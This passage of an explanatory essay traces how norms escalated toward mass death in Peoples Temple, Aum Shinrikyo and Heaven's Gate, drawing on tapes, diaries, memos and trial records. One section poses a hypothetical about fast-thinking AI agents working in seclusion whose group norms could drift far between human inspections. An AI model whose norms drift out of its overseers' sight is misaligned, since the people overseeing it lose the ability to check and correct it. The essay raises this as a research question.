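# Escalation of Norms in Closed High-Demand Groups under Charismatic Leaders

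## What closed high-demand groups are, and the question they raise

A high-demand group is one that claims most of its members' time, money, relationships and obedience. It is closed to the extent that members rarely meet outsiders and get their news through the group. The best-known cases are religious communities, but political cells and communes can also fit the description. Most such groups never kill anyone, but a few have ended in mass death. Three of those left unusually rich records: Peoples Temple, an American church that lost more than 900 members at its settlement in Guyana in 1978; Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement built on yoga and Buddhist teaching, whose members attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995; and Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members killed themselves in 1997 in the belief that they were leaving for a higher level of existence.

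People joined these groups for racial equality, spiritual training or salvation, not to kill or die, and what the group regarded as normal changed around them. Norm escalation is a series of changes in which each newly accepted practice makes a more extreme one acceptable. A drift towards extremes qualifies only if each step helps bring about the next. Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, used the phrase "revolutionary suicide" for the risk of death that people run when they challenge an oppressive system. The scholar of religion Rebecca Moore writes in *Peoples Temple* (2006) that at Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana, the phrase came to cover a test of loyalty and a threat to outsiders, and that residents came forward to declare themselves willing to die. The order of events does not show whether those declarations made the deaths easier or merely preceded them.

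### Charisma, total institutions and greedy institutions

The standard account of a leader's hold over followers comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), which classifies legitimate authority by why people accept it. Under legal authority, people obey rules and the officials whom the rules empower. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief who holds power through custom and is bound by it. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief in a person's exceptional gifts, whether or not the gifts are real, so Weber treated shamans, war heroes and a possible swindler alike.

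Weber described a charismatic leader's following as having no fixed rules, formal hierarchy, salaries or precedents. The leader decides case by case and can impose new obligations at will. Followers have a duty to recognise the leader's mission, so resisting a new demand counts as a fault rather than a difference of opinion. This authority is fragile because it needs proof, originally miracles, and Weber expected it to disappear if the leader went too long without success or failed to benefit the followers. Jim Jones, who founded Peoples Temple, faked faith healings with associates' help, and Moore quotes the sociologist John R. Hall's view that Jones did so partly to cultivate a messianic image. A leader who lacks proof therefore has a motive to escalate. Weber did not claim that the search for proof must end in violence, and he also described how charisma can settle into routine.

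Two other concepts describe the setting in which such a leader may operate. In *Asylums*, Erving Goffman (1961) defined a total institution as a place where many people in a similar situation live and work together under formal administration, cut off from the wider society for a considerable time. Its members sleep, work and play in one place, under one authority and one plan, whereas most people in modern societies keep these parts of life separate. The sociologist Lewis Coser used the term "greedy institution" for one that demands undivided time and loyalty, which people give voluntarily. In return, loyal followers get benefits that the institution grants to no one else (Egger de Campo, *Contemporary Greedy Institutions*, 2013).

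Goffman drew mainly on mental hospitals and prisons, which hold people against their will, but he also counted monasteries as total institutions. The sociologist Mikaela Sundberg has compared obedience in two kinds of total institution that people enter voluntarily. Staff in Goffman's hospitals and prisons often worked an eight-hour day and then went home, so people who lived by outside norms came in every morning. A religious settlement may lack that safeguard, as Jonestown did, where the leaders lived on the site.

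The two concepts also differ in why members stay. Physical barriers such as walls, water or forest can keep people in, and so can exit cost, which is what a member loses or risks by leaving. A commitment mechanism is a practice, such as giving up property or family ties, that makes staying more attractive or raises exit cost. Jonestown combined physical barriers with exit costs. Jungle surrounded it, residents pooled their income, and most had relatives there.

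### The dispute over the word "cult"

These groups are commonly called "cults", but many scholars avoid the word, which has no agreed scholarly definition. *The C Word* (2024), an essay on a London School of Economics blog, lists strange beliefs, tight control, duplicitous leaders and undesirable politics among the things a speaker might mean by it. The word is also pejorative. *'Cult' Rhetoric in the 21st Century* (Thomas and Graham-Hyde, 2024) describes a 2021 survey with more than 2,000 responses, in which respondents commonly used "cult" and saw it as negative. They were more likely to see "new religious movement" as neutral, but less likely to use it.

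From the 1970s onwards, the movements, their opponents and the media competed to have policy makers and the public accept their own selective pictures, as the sociologist Eileen Barker recounts in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011). Barker founded the organisation Inform in response. Inform prefers not to label any particular group because, as *When is a Group a Cult?* explains, "cult" and "sect" often reveal more about the speaker's attitude than about the movement. Thomas and Graham-Hyde reject "cult" as a scholarly category, but accept that former members who suffered harm can find the word empowering.

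The term "new religious movement" also has weaknesses, because scholars disagree on what counts as religious and no movement stays new. It fits Jonestown awkwardly, since notes from August 1978 contain instructions for residents to tell visitors that they did not "have" church there.

The term "high-demand group" has drawn a sharper objection. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces it to a 1972 book by Dean Kelley on the growth of conservative churches, which used "high demand movements" as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for organising facts. By 1979 opponents of cults had adopted the phrase as a more persuasive synonym for "cult", and Laycock argues that people now use it to present the old prejudice as expertise. That criticism is right when the term is used as a diagnosis, but weaker when it describes how much a group demands of its members, which an outsider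 can check by asking about working hours, income, contact with relatives and freedom to refuse. By that measure a strict monastery is a high-demand group and a Sunday congregation with bizarre beliefs is not, but neither classification makes the group dangerous.

### How long the change took

The dates below only partly support the common picture of these disasters, in which an ordinary congregation turns deadly within a few years.

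| Group | Founding | First known step towards violence | Final event | Deaths in final event | Founding to first step | First step to final event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple | Mid-1950s, Indianapolis | By 1973: discussion of suicide | 18 November 1978: killings and mass deaths in Guyana | 918 | About 18 years | About 5 years |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 1984, Tokyo, as a yoga class | 1988: leaders conceal a follower's death in training; first murder in 1989 | 20 March 1995: attack on the Tokyo subway | 13; a fourteenth victim died in 2020 | About 4 years | 6 to 7 years |
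| Heaven's Gate | About 1975, western United States | About 1994: the leader raises the possibility of suicide | March 1997: group suicide in California | 39 | About 19 years | About 3 years |

The figure for Peoples Temple combines 909 deaths at Jonestown, five at a nearby airstrip and four in Georgetown, Guyana's capital. Many of the dead were children, which is one reason "mass suicide" is a poor description of the event. Aum's members had also killed people before the subway attack.

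Heaven's Gate existed for more than two decades before its members killed themselves, and for much of that time they expected to board a spacecraft alive. For the other two groups, the length of the escalation depends on where one starts counting. The mass deaths in Peoples Temple came about 23 years after its founding, five years after the first known discussion of suicide, and little more than a year after the mass move to Guyana in 1977. Aum comes closest to the common picture of rapid escalation. Some four years passed between its start as a yoga class and the death it concealed, and another six or more before the subway attack.

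The dates given for the first known step towards violence are uncertain. Earlier talk of death may have gone unrecorded, and an event can be recognised as a first step only in hindsight, since many religious groups discuss martyrdom and go no further. Even so, two of the three groups spent nearly two decades under a charismatic leader before anything in the record points towards mass death. Time under such a leader is therefore a poor predictor by itself, and an explanation has to account for the timing of the change.

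### Four suspected causes and a rival

Most explanations based on a group's internal workings rely on isolation, control of outside information, growing commitment and the leader. Isolation separates members from friends and neighbours who would be alarmed by a new practice. Control of information is distinct from isolation, since a remote group can receive uncensored post and a suburban group can screen everything its members read. Jonestown had both isolation and filtered news. On several surviving tapes, Jones reads residents the news from Eastern Bloc countries.

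Commitment can grow because each sacrifice makes it more painful to admit that the earlier ones were a mistake. The sociologist Janja Lalich uses the term "bounded choice" for decisions that feel free to members but are made within a closed system of belief and control. A group can also become more extreme on average without anyone changing their mind, through selective exit, in which the least committed members leave. If ten members have commitment scores from 1 to 10 and the lowest three leave, the average rises from 5.5 to 7. Moore thinks people who disagreed with the Temple's politics probably left in this way.

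The leader is the most obvious explanation for the escalation, and perhaps the one that outsiders most overrate. The sociologist James T. Richardson wrote of a "myth of the omnipotent leader" and a related myth of the passive, brainwashed follower. ReligionLink's guide for journalists, *Reporting on New Religious Movements (NRMs)*, applies both to Jonestown. Some Temple members knew that the healings were fake but stayed because they thought the work for racial equality mattered far more. Deception by Jones therefore can't explain why everyone stayed.

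Many scholars of religion stress conflict with outsiders as a rival explanation. They distinguish internal causes, such as doctrine or leadership crises, from external causes, which come from opponents such as relatives, the press and the police. Moore, whose sister Annie lived at Jonestown, argues that accounts confined to internal causes understate the opponents' responsibility. After complaints about the Temple, US customs officers searched its shipments. They found no weapons, but they delayed medical supplies. The Social Security Administration also temporarily held up elderly residents' cheques, and Moore judges that people would have starved without them. Other scholars give outside pressure less weight in this case, pointing out that Jonestown faced an unarmed congressman and reporters, while the Branch Davidians, a religious group in Texas, faced armed federal agents in 1993. Heaven's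 Gate met much weaker opposition than either group, which makes external conflict hard to defend as a general explanation.

Internal and external causes can also reinforce each other. Jonestown's isolation alarmed relatives, who campaigned for investigations, and the investigations gave residents reason to believe Jones's warnings of a siege. Once this cycle begins, it makes little sense to ask which side caused the escalation, though one can still ask what would have interrupted it.

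### The question about fast minds

Fast minds are minds that do much more thinking per calendar day than ordinary humans. They might be emulated people (human minds run as software), enhanced people or AI systems. A mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a human has a speed-up factor of 100. Its subjective time, meaning time as it experiences it, is calendar time multiplied by that factor, so one calendar week would hold almost two subjective years. If a team of fast minds worked in seclusion and dealt mostly with its own members, which conditions of closed high-demand groups would recur, and could its norms change as much between two human inspections as those of Peoples Temple did over two decades? The answer depends largely on what drives escalation, because conversations, loyalty tests and internal quarrels would speed up with the minds, while lawsuits, press campaigns and official visits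 would still take the same calendar time. Part of this question can already be tested with groups of AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps with memory, tools or messages to one another.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

Tapes, diaries, letters and court files can show what people said and did, and often when, without the distortion of hindsight, but they contain only what someone chose to keep. The recording of the last meeting at Jonestown starts and stops, as many earlier tapes do, because Jones habitually edited while recording. Interviews reveal doubts and motives that nobody wrote down at the time, but they rely on memory and on whoever is willing to talk. Thomas and Graham-Hyde criticise their own field for dismissing leavers as biased while scrutinising current members less, even though groups often show visiting researchers an idealised version of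 themselves. Leavers who speak publicly are not typical either. Thomas and Graham-Hyde cite an estimate that only about 0.23 percent of former members in the United Kingdom publicly criticise their old movements.

Comparing violent and peaceful groups can show whether a suspected cause is more common among the violent ones, but there are so few violent groups that several explanations will usually fit them equally well. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because researchers assign people to conditions at random. However, the participants are mostly strangers who go home the same day, and researchers could not ethically let escalation run to its end. A mathematical model can prove that a mechanism such as selective exit is enough to make a group extreme under stated assumptions, but not that a real group met those assumptions. With AI agents, researchers can repeat the same history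 many times and vary one condition. But language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about cults, so an agent that acts like a cult member may be reproducing a story from its training data.

The famous disasters are also a selected sample. Historians study Jonestown because of how it ended. Most of the thousands of new religions that became visible in the West after the Second World War were no better or worse than older ones, according to IAI News' *21st Century Cults*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five violent groups and 1,000 peaceful ones all had charismatic leaders. Someone who read only about the five would find such a leader in every disaster, but couldn't tell that only about one in 200 groups with such a leader ended in disaster.

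Jonestown may be unrepresentative even of high-demand groups. About two-thirds of the Temple's members in Guyana were Black, and most Jonestown residents were children, teenagers or older people, while psychiatrists at the time described the typical recruit as white, middle-class and about 22 years old. Cases chosen because they ended in disaster can still refute the claim that some condition is necessary, since one disaster without it is enough. Showing that a condition is sufficient would also require looking for groups that met it and harmed no one, which this selection leaves out.

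## Peoples Temple: the record in tapes, diaries and letters

Members of Peoples Temple taped their meetings, kept diaries and wrote reports on one another, and US officials recovered thousands of documents at Jonestown after the deaths. The Jonestown Institute, an online archive at San Diego State University, publishes much of this material. Rebecca Moore manages the archive with her husband, Fielding McGehee. Besides Annie, Moore lost another sister at Jonestown, Carolyn Layton, who was one of Jones's closest aides. These family ties are a reason to check Moore's interpretations against the documents, some of which show Layton planning for mass death. In *Peoples Temple and Jonestown in the Twenty-First Century* (2022), Moore generally trusts papers and tapes from the time over interviews given forty years later.

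### Indianapolis and Redwood Valley

Jones and his wife Marceline, a nurse, opened a small interracial church in segregated Indianapolis in 1954. Its successor, founded the next year, soon took the name Peoples Temple. The congregation gave away meals, ran homes for the elderly and pressed white businesses to serve Black customers. In 1961 Jones became director of the city's human rights commission and persuaded several restaurants and a cinema to integrate. His family received threatening letters and phone calls in response, so his later warnings about enemies drew on real experience.

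In 1965 about 140 followers, Black and white in roughly equal numbers, moved with Jones to Redwood Valley in rural northern California. Jones feared nuclear war, but Moore thinks he also moved because he was recasting himself as a prophet, a role newcomers would accept more readily than people who had known him for years. Membership had also fallen during his two years in Brazil, and he wanted a tighter hold on the group. The move separated members from their old neighbours and made them depend more on him.

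Jones had predicted a nuclear holocaust for 15 July 1967. None came, and the Temple grew anyway. The Jonestown Institute's *People's Temple Dates and events* (2012), a chronology compiled from books and Temple papers, lists 86 members in 1966 and 136 in 1968. The 1966 figure is well below the 140 people who had moved a year earlier. If both counts are right, more than a third of the migrants had dropped out, which would fit selective exit. However, one count may include children or occasional worshippers whom the other leaves out.

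In Redwood Valley, members began to confess their faults in front of the group and accept punishment, a practice they called "catharsis". Some offences were trivial, such as chewing gum or buying a ticket to a baseball game with money that could have gone to the church. Others were serious, including sexual abuse of children, but Moore believes most confessions were invented because insiders knew what the leaders expected to hear. Even an invented confession worked as a commitment mechanism, because it gave Jones and the congregation power over the member, who had more to lose by leaving after publicly admitting to a crime.

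The punishments became violent. Deanna Mertle, who left in 1975 and later sued the Temple, told a newspaper that she had seen 300 beatings and that the youngest victim was four. Mertle was hostile to the Temple, but she was not the only witness. According to the Jonestown Institute's *Timeline*, another member, Neva Sly, fled in 1976 after a beating, and a radio station manager saw the welts on her legs and helped her find somewhere to live.

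In the summer of 1972 the Temple staged an attempt on Jones's life. Moore thinks it was meant to win his followers' sympathy and awe. Jones's son Stephan later explained on tape that the message was that enemies "would be constantly trying to snuff us out". Black members did face real attacks in the streets and at school, which must have made the staged one easier to believe. According to the Institute's chronology, the Temple set up a security force that May, and members took a police gun course during the summer. The *San Francisco Examiner* began its critical series only in September, so the Temple was preparing for armed enemies before it had a serious opponent in the press.

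### From talk of suicide to a test

Eight young adults left the Temple in 1973. In an eleven-page letter to Jones, they complained about racism in promotions, a lack of revolutionary commitment and the staff's preoccupation with sex. They believed in the cause and accused the leaders of betraying it, so their departure was the reverse of selective exit. It removed people who could have opposed Jones on the Temple's own principles.

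The Institute's chronology dates their letter to August and their departure to September. That month the Planning Commission, which decided policy, also chose to look for a settlement elsewhere, and on 8 October the directors resolved to build an agricultural mission in Guyana. The first known discussion of suicide also dates from 1973. Jones had been looking for refuges since the early 1960s, so the timing does not show that the departures caused both the Guyana plan and the discussion of suicide.

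The leaders later turned the talk into a loyalty test, in which members of the Planning Commission had to drink what they believed was poison. The chronology dates the test to 1 January 1976, citing the sociologist John R. Hall, but this date is uncertain. The chronology marks some of its own entries as belonging to the wrong year, and it tentatively dates the creation of the Planning Commission to 1974 even though it lists a decision by the commission in 1973. Some writers also refer to more than one suicide rehearsal in the United States, so there may have been more than one test. If the date is roughly right, the test came well after the *Examiner*'s critical series of 1972 but before a damaging magazine exposé and the relatives' organised campaign, both in 1977.

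It also came at the height of the Temple's respectability. During 1976 Jones shared a stage with the mayor of Los Angeles, met the Democratic candidate for vice president and joined San Francisco's housing authority. Temple members worked in schools and welfare offices, among colleagues who didn't know about the beatings or the test. A closed inner circle took the early steps in the middle of a large city, so physical isolation can't have been necessary for them.

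### What residents of Jonestown could know, and what leaving required

Settlers began clearing the jungle in 1974, and survivors remember the first years as hopeful. Jones moved to Guyana in June 1977. Weeks later the magazine *New West* published former members' allegations of beatings, fake cures and pressure to hand over property. About 1,000 people emigrated in 1977 and 1978, overwhelming a small settlement that still lacked enough housing.

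Jonestown lay six miles from the airstrip at Port Kaituma and more than 125 miles from the capital, Georgetown. Edith Roller, a former college teacher in her sixties, arrived by boat in January 1978. Her journal is the fullest surviving account of daily life there. The day after she landed, staff searched the newcomers' luggage, sent extra belongings to a warehouse and collected all medicines for the nurses to give out. Parcels that newcomers had carried for other residents also went to the warehouse first.

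Jones supplied most of the news. On 3 February Roller heard him explain over the loudspeakers why China's support for Chile's military government was reprehensible. He wanted his staff to be "clear on subject". In May she copied the news from lists that a colleague had prepared for teachers. In June she read the news board before an appointment at the medical office so that she would be ready to discuss the news.

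Residents also had to write the news down. Rita Tupper, who called herself Rita Lenin, checked one batch of papers for Jones and reported the results in *Responses to What One Would Do with Their Body*. Adults were supposed to write two pages and high-school students three. She noted that nearly everyone had used the same wording, evidently copied from the board, and she listed 20 people who had written too little. Jones could see from the papers who was failing to repeat the approved version, but he can't have learned much about what people thought.

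The leaders spoke to Georgetown and San Francisco by radio and told other residents the answers. Relatives accused the Temple of censoring letters and holding residents' passports. Members also watched one another. While still in San Francisco, Roller reported a woman whose talk she considered "dangerous among our members".

Someone who wanted to leave needed transport, money, documents and a way past the guards, and might have to abandon relatives. Deborah Layton, Carolyn's former sister-in-law, escaped in May 1978 with help from the US consul, but she had worked on the Temple's finances and knew far more about its dealings with the outside world than a field worker did. *Peoples Temple: From Social Movement to Total Institution* (2008), which draws on her memoir and on interviews with another survivor, describes field shifts of 12 to 14 hours and disapproval of close friendships. Those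 conditions made it hard even to find out whether anyone else wanted to leave.

### White Nights

Jones used the term "White Night" for a crisis in which the whole community might die. Survivors disagree about how many there were, partly because they mean different things by the term. The Jonestown Institute's *What are White Nights?* distinguishes four meanings.

| What counts as a White Night | Number at Jonestown |
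|---|---|
| Residents armed themselves and stayed up for days, expecting an attack | Two or three |
| People came to the microphone to pledge that they would die, that night if necessary | About a dozen |
| Jones kept the community up all night to discuss problems and used the term | Almost every week |
| Jones mentioned death at a community meeting | Almost 100 |

We can learn little about rehearsals from the highest figure, but it shows how ordinary the subject had become. The lowest figure covers the armed alerts. One of these began on 5 September 1977, the day before a court hearing about a five-year-old boy, John Victor Stoen. His mother, Grace Stoen, had left the Temple and wanted him back, but Jones claimed to be his father and refused to give him up. Jones convinced residents that a sniper had shot at him and that an attack was imminent, and for six nights they stood guard around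 the settlement with farm tools.

The leaders treated the custody case as a threat to the whole group. In a memo headed *To Whom It May Concern*, probably from late 1977, Carolyn Layton wrote that losing the boy would be "number one in a series of similar attempts". She added that "we have decided that we would die if that were required". By then, dying for the cause had come to mean dying rather than let an outside authority take one child.

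On 16 February 1978 the leaders rehearsed the deaths with almost the entire community. Roller described the day in her journal. The loudspeakers woke everyone at six. Jones said that a friendly Guyanese minister had lost his post and that the army was on manoeuvres nearby. Residents spent hours discussing where they might flee and voted several times, usually for somewhere in Africa. Roller submitted a written proposal to save the young people by sending them abroad, but nobody read it aloud.

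Jones then announced that they had no alternative to "revolutionary suicide". People could express reservations, but "those who did were required to be first". Residents lined up to take what they believed was poison, and Roller saw very few protests. She thought the threat did not justify dying and half suspected that the poison was not real, but resolved to take it without hesitation and be "a credit to myself". Before her turn, Jones told them it was harmless. That evening the meeting moved on to whether the choir should visit churches in Georgetown.

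The *Timeline*, following an earlier book by Moore, traces the alert to a dispute over the Jonestown doctor's licence. Roller's long entry does not mention a licence, so either she left it out or residents were preparing to die without knowing what had caused the crisis.

Survivors rarely recall this mixture of doubt, pride and obedience, because they know how Jonestown ended. Roller wrote without that knowledge, and her entry shows that a person could disbelieve the argument, suspect a trick and still join the line. The journal is limited as evidence because she kept it in Guyana at Jones's request and may have expected him to read it. It may also be incomplete, since she heard that some of her drafts had probably been burnt when leaders destroyed papers for fear of a search.

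In the rehearsal, residents practised lining up and saw what happened to objectors. Sceptics also gained a reason to go along with the next announcement, since it might be another test. On 13 May, a day after Deborah Layton gave the US consul a sworn statement, Jones again proposed suicide, and many residents voted to carry it out that night. By October, residents at such meetings were required to declare themselves willing to die.

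### The written answers

Jones also had residents write down what they would do in a final White Night. Tupper's summaries of their answers are undated. Many wanted to die fighting or to kill named defectors first, and several said they would prefer this to suicide. Shirley Hicks also wanted to die fighting, but added that otherwise she would "do whatever Dad says". Rosa Keaton wrote that each White Night had made her "stronger, and more committed", which is close to a first-hand description of norm escalation.

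Other answers were less compliant. Geneva Beal wanted a long life and hoped to see the children grow up. Carol Dennis doubted that anyone knew what they would do. More than 20 people gave no personal statement. Tupper's notes show why the replies are poor evidence of private belief. When one man did not mention killing former members, she pointed out the omission to Jones.

People's actions in November also show how little their answers meant. Patty Parks wrote that she was ready to die for the cause, but she left with Congressman Ryan and died when Temple gunmen attacked his party. Hyacinth Thrash promised to kill enemies, but survived because she was asleep and nobody noticed her, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple and Women's Roles Timeline*. Lue Ester Lewis gave no statement, yet on the final tape she tells a dissenter to prepare to die.

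In late summer 1978 Carolyn Layton, an aide to Jones, set out options for him in a memo, *Analysis of Future Prospects*. They included returning to the United States, staying put, sending Jones and the children to Cuba, and a "final stand". She thought that death for everyone would be "about the best alternative" if there were a good way to ensure it. But she also thought that no method was certain, that some people would rather denounce the Temple than die, and that some of the young would fight for an ideal but could not accept planning their own deaths. Although she had seen the pledges, she expected refusals. By this stage the leaders were discussing how to carry out a mass death, while residents were still being asked to say that they were willing.

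### The last day

Leo Ryan, a California congressman whose constituents included worried relatives of Jonestown residents, reached the settlement on 17 November with reporters and four of the relatives. The first evening went well. The next day a man attacked Ryan with a knife, and 15 residents left with him, along with a loyal member who was pretending to defect. At the airstrip, gunmen from Jonestown killed Ryan, three journalists and Patricia Parks, one of the departing residents.

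Jones had meanwhile called the residents together. McGehee's *Q042 Transcript* contains the surviving record of the meeting. Jones told the residents that soldiers would come and torture the children, and he asked for dissenting opinions. Christine Miller asked whether it was too late to go to Russia, which the Temple had considered as a refuge. When Jones said that Russia would no longer want them, she replied that "as long as there's life, there's hope". She said that the babies deserved to live, that killing themselves would let their enemies win, and that everyone had a right to choose their own destiny.

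Jones answered Miller calmly and said several times he was listening. Others were harsher. Jim McElvane told her, "you're only standing here because he was here in the first place". Lewis talked over her until Miller asked Jones to make Lewis sit down. The crowd applauded Jones and shouted during the argument, and one man said they were all ready to die if Jones told them to. Miller complained that people became hostile when she spoke, and then gave up. A woman then said she had once felt as Miller did, but the departures had broken her heart and they "might as well end it now".

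Nobody on the tape openly takes Miller's side. Another woman starts to ask whether Jones wants them to die, but he talks over her. Silence on this recording is weak evidence of agreement, because other objections may have gone unrecorded. Another annotated version, *1978 11 18 Death Tape Q042 Transcript*, counts at least 80 pauses in 44 minutes and suggests that Jones expected outsiders to find the tape. He may have kept Miller's objection on it because appearing to win the argument made the decision look like the community's own.

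Adults killed the children first. Children can't consent to die, so these deaths were murder, not suicide. The killings also changed the choice facing the adults. One woman had said in the written answers that she would lose the will to live once the children were dead. On the tape, people cry and Jones orders them to stop.

No one knows how many adults died unwillingly. Guyana's chief pathologist examined at least 70 bodies in the field, found physical signs that other people had given some of them the poison, and estimated that 700 people had died against their will. A coroner's jury first ruled every death a suicide. After the magistrate objected, it ruled that all but three were murders. Pathologists did only seven full autopsies, too few to test either conclusion.

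Sources also disagree about the use of force. The Temple's lawyer Mark Lane, who was not at the meeting, wrote in 1982 that scores of armed guards surrounded the crowd. The scholar of religion Catherine Wessinger, in her *Foreword* to Mary Maaga's *Hearing the Voices of Jonestown* (1998), finds no evidence of physical coercion and points out that some able-bodied adults escaped. But she accepts that the children, probably many elderly people, and dissidents whom the leaders had drugged and confined had no choice. Her argument is strongest for the healthy adults who helped to carry out the plan. The theoretical chance of escaping into the jungle is weak evidence that anyone else consented.

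A letter written that day for whoever found it says that "we have all chosen to die for this cause". Miller's words on the tape are enough to show that this was false, so even a document written on the day can be propaganda.

### Jones or the circle around him

The familiar account attributes everything to Jones. Moore once came close to this view in *The Last To Die* (1985), where she wrote that he planned Ryan's death "as carefully as he planned his own". Maaga shifts attention to his aides. As Wessinger summarises her argument, Jones lost power after he left California, and a group of young, college-educated white women, together with a few key men, did most to make the decision and carry it out. Maaga argues in her introduction that these leaders came to value the Temple as a symbol more than the lives of its members, most of whom were Black and working-class.

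There is some evidence for Jones's decline in the last weeks. He was ill and dependent on drugs. He let Ryan in only after Marceline and other leaders persuaded him. On 14 November he ordered the Jonestown basketball team, which included three of his sons, to come home from a tournament in Georgetown, and they refused. The players were in a city more than 125 miles from Jonestown, with another game to prepare for. But on 18 November a Temple member in Georgetown, just as far from Jonestown, killed her three children and herself after orders arrived by radio.

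Layton's memo can support either reading. She assesses the options as a strategist, disagrees with Jones about Cuba and gives instructions to other aides. But she also writes as if she expects him to decide. She reminds him that he has "always seemed sure" that the leaders could kill themselves and the babies, and reports that the prospect always horrified Marceline. She predicts that order would collapse if he left. The tape can also support either reading, since other people silenced Miller but Jones called for the poison.

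Maaga's argument is therefore more convincing about who prepared the plan than about who could have stopped it. Jones could no longer get everything he wanted, and he needed people to write the memos, obtain the poison and quiet the objectors. But nothing in these documents shows the aides acting against his wishes. A leader who is losing control may also be more dangerous than a secure one, because a final act of obedience would end any doubt about his authority. This is only a conjecture, and its best support is the basketball team's refusal four days before the deaths.

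### How much the opponents contributed

Former members and residents' families formed the Concerned Relatives in 1977. They went to court, briefed reporters and lobbied Congress, and in April 1978 they delivered a list of alleged human rights violations to the Temple. Some of their warnings were accurate. In June Deborah Layton told the press that she feared a mass suicide. Inside Jonestown, however, the campaign seemed to confirm Jones's warnings, and 600 residents signed a resolution against Ryan's visit.

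The major alerts closely followed outside events: the custody hearing in September 1977, the trouble with the Guyanese government in February 1978, Deborah Layton's escape in May and Ryan's visit in November. Pressure from opponents therefore explains much of the timing, and without Ryan's visit the residents would probably not have died on that day. But that pressure can't explain how the process began, because the staged shooting, the beatings and the first loyalty test all came before the Concerned Relatives existed.

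The leaders had also considered reducing the pressure by letting anyone leave who wished to. Gene Chaikin, a Temple lawyer, wanted to do this, which would have removed the relatives' main complaint. Layton's memo gives the reasons against it. The Temple needed the pensions of the old and the labour of the young, discipline would suffer, and those who left would talk about how the Temple had treated them. Only 15 residents left with Ryan, and Miller told the last meeting that this was too few to justify everyone else giving up their lives.

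## Aum Shinrikyo: the record in sermons, trials and interviews

Because Aum Shinrikyo hid its violence even from most of its members, much of the evidence comes from the police raids, confessions and trials that followed the subway attack of March 1995. The defendants had reasons to slant their accounts. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart specialist who took part in the attack, confessed early, and the court cited this when it sentenced him to life imprisonment rather than death. The founder, Shoko Asahara, blamed his disciples.

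Tapes recorded before the arrests avoid that problem. In 2007 an anonymous former leader gave the Nanzan Institute for Religion and Culture more than a thousand items, including recordings of secret meetings. Manabu Watanabe, a scholar of religion at the institute, used some of the tapes to check when Asahara first spoke of killing as a religious act (*南山宗教文化研究所所蔵オウム真理教関係未公開資料の意義について*, 2009). Watanabe had once advised the defence of a former Aum leader, but this finding favoured the prosecution.

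Interviews cover some of what nobody recorded. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders for a 2011 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Some were on death row, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out, and had an obvious motive to say they had been following orders. The novelist Haruki Murakami interviewed members and former members who had taken no part in the crimes. Their accounts are more useful for understanding why people joined than how the leaders made decisions.

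### From yoga class to commune

Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up in a poor family in southern Japan and attended a boarding school for the blind, although he had some sight. In Tokyo he practised acupuncture and sold herbal remedies. He joined Agonshu, a new religion that taught people to free themselves from bad karma, the harmful results of past deeds. In February 1984 he started his own yoga class with about 15 followers.

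In 1985 an occult magazine reported that Asahara could levitate, and he said that the Hindu god Shiva had chosen him to build an ideal society. In 1986 he claimed to have reached final liberation in the Himalayas. Followers could now become renunciates, who gave their property to the group, cut ties with their families and lived in its centres. Watanabe's chronology puts membership at 35 in October 1986 and 1,300 in July 1987, when the group took the name Aum Shinrikyo. By August 1988, when Aum opened a headquarters near Mount Fuji, it had 3,000 members.

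The mood that summer was hopeful. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) describes plans for "Lotus Villages" that would provide food, schooling, work and medical care. Asahara taught that Aum could prevent a nuclear war if it produced 30,000 enlightened people before the end of the century. Although the movement was growing fast, he was failing by his own measure. By 1989, only 52 people had achieved the "awakening of kundalini", a release of bodily energy that Aum treated as an early stage of the path.

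The renunciates had given up careers and families for a quick route to liberation, but Asahara could not say clearly what counted as progress, and he kept adding stages. In the autumn of 1988, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he began beating disciples, including his wife, when they held back from the exercises.

Aum justified ill-treatment with an altered version of Agonshu's teaching about karma, saying that victims were using up their bad karma. Watanabe (1996) thinks this gave senior renunciates a convenient reason to abuse junior ones. It also meant that a victim's pain, ordinarily a warning sign, counted as evidence that the treatment was working.

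### The concealed death

In September or October 1988, a follower named Terayuki Majima died during training at the Mount Fuji headquarters. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, wrote in Fair Observer that cold-water exercises had caused Majima's heart to fail. Asahara and his closest disciples feared that the news would discredit his methods and endanger Aum's legal status, so they secretly burnt the body, which was a crime.

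Shuji Taguchi, a renunciate who knew about the cover-up, then decided to leave. Reader writes that Taguchi meant to report the death to the police. Watanabe adds that Taguchi reportedly said he would leave even if he had to kill the guru. Leaders locked him in a shipping container. At a meeting, senior disciples were asked whether they could kill if the guru ordered it, and the main ones said they could. Disciples murdered Taguchi in February 1989.

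Aum was then seeking recognition as a religious corporation, which would bring tax exemptions. Tokyo officials inspected it on 17 January and 21 February. It applied on 1 March and received recognition on 25 August. The leaders therefore had a practical reason to silence Taguchi at a time when no organised opponents were campaigning against them.

Before the cover-up, Aum lost labour and donations when a renunciate left. Afterwards, a departing member who knew about Majima could send its leaders to prison. Killing Taguchi removed one witness and gave everyone involved a worse secret to keep. This is norm escalation in the strict sense, because the first crime created the motive for the second. The second was not inevitable, since the leaders could still have reported the accidental death, although doing so would have damaged Aum, perhaps badly.

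### Did the doctrine come before the murder?

Aum called such killings *poa*, from a Tibetan term for the transfer of consciousness. In Tibetan Buddhism, a powerful lama is said to be able to send the soul of a dying person or animal to a higher realm. Asahara at first performed rituals of this kind for dead members and their relatives, but later used the same word for killing people. On this view, someone who was harming Aum was building up karma so bad that they would spend ages in hell. A master who had them killed would be doing them a favour, because he would stop them from adding to that karma and could secure them a better rebirth.

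Reader argues that the new meaning arose from the need to justify Majima's death and Taguchi's murder. The scholar Hiromi Shimada similarly suggested that Asahara preached about killing to rationalise what his disciples had done to Taguchi. Prosecutors argued that the preaching about killing came first. They quoted a talk from January 1987, two years before the murder, but for a long time scholars had no recording to check the quotation against.

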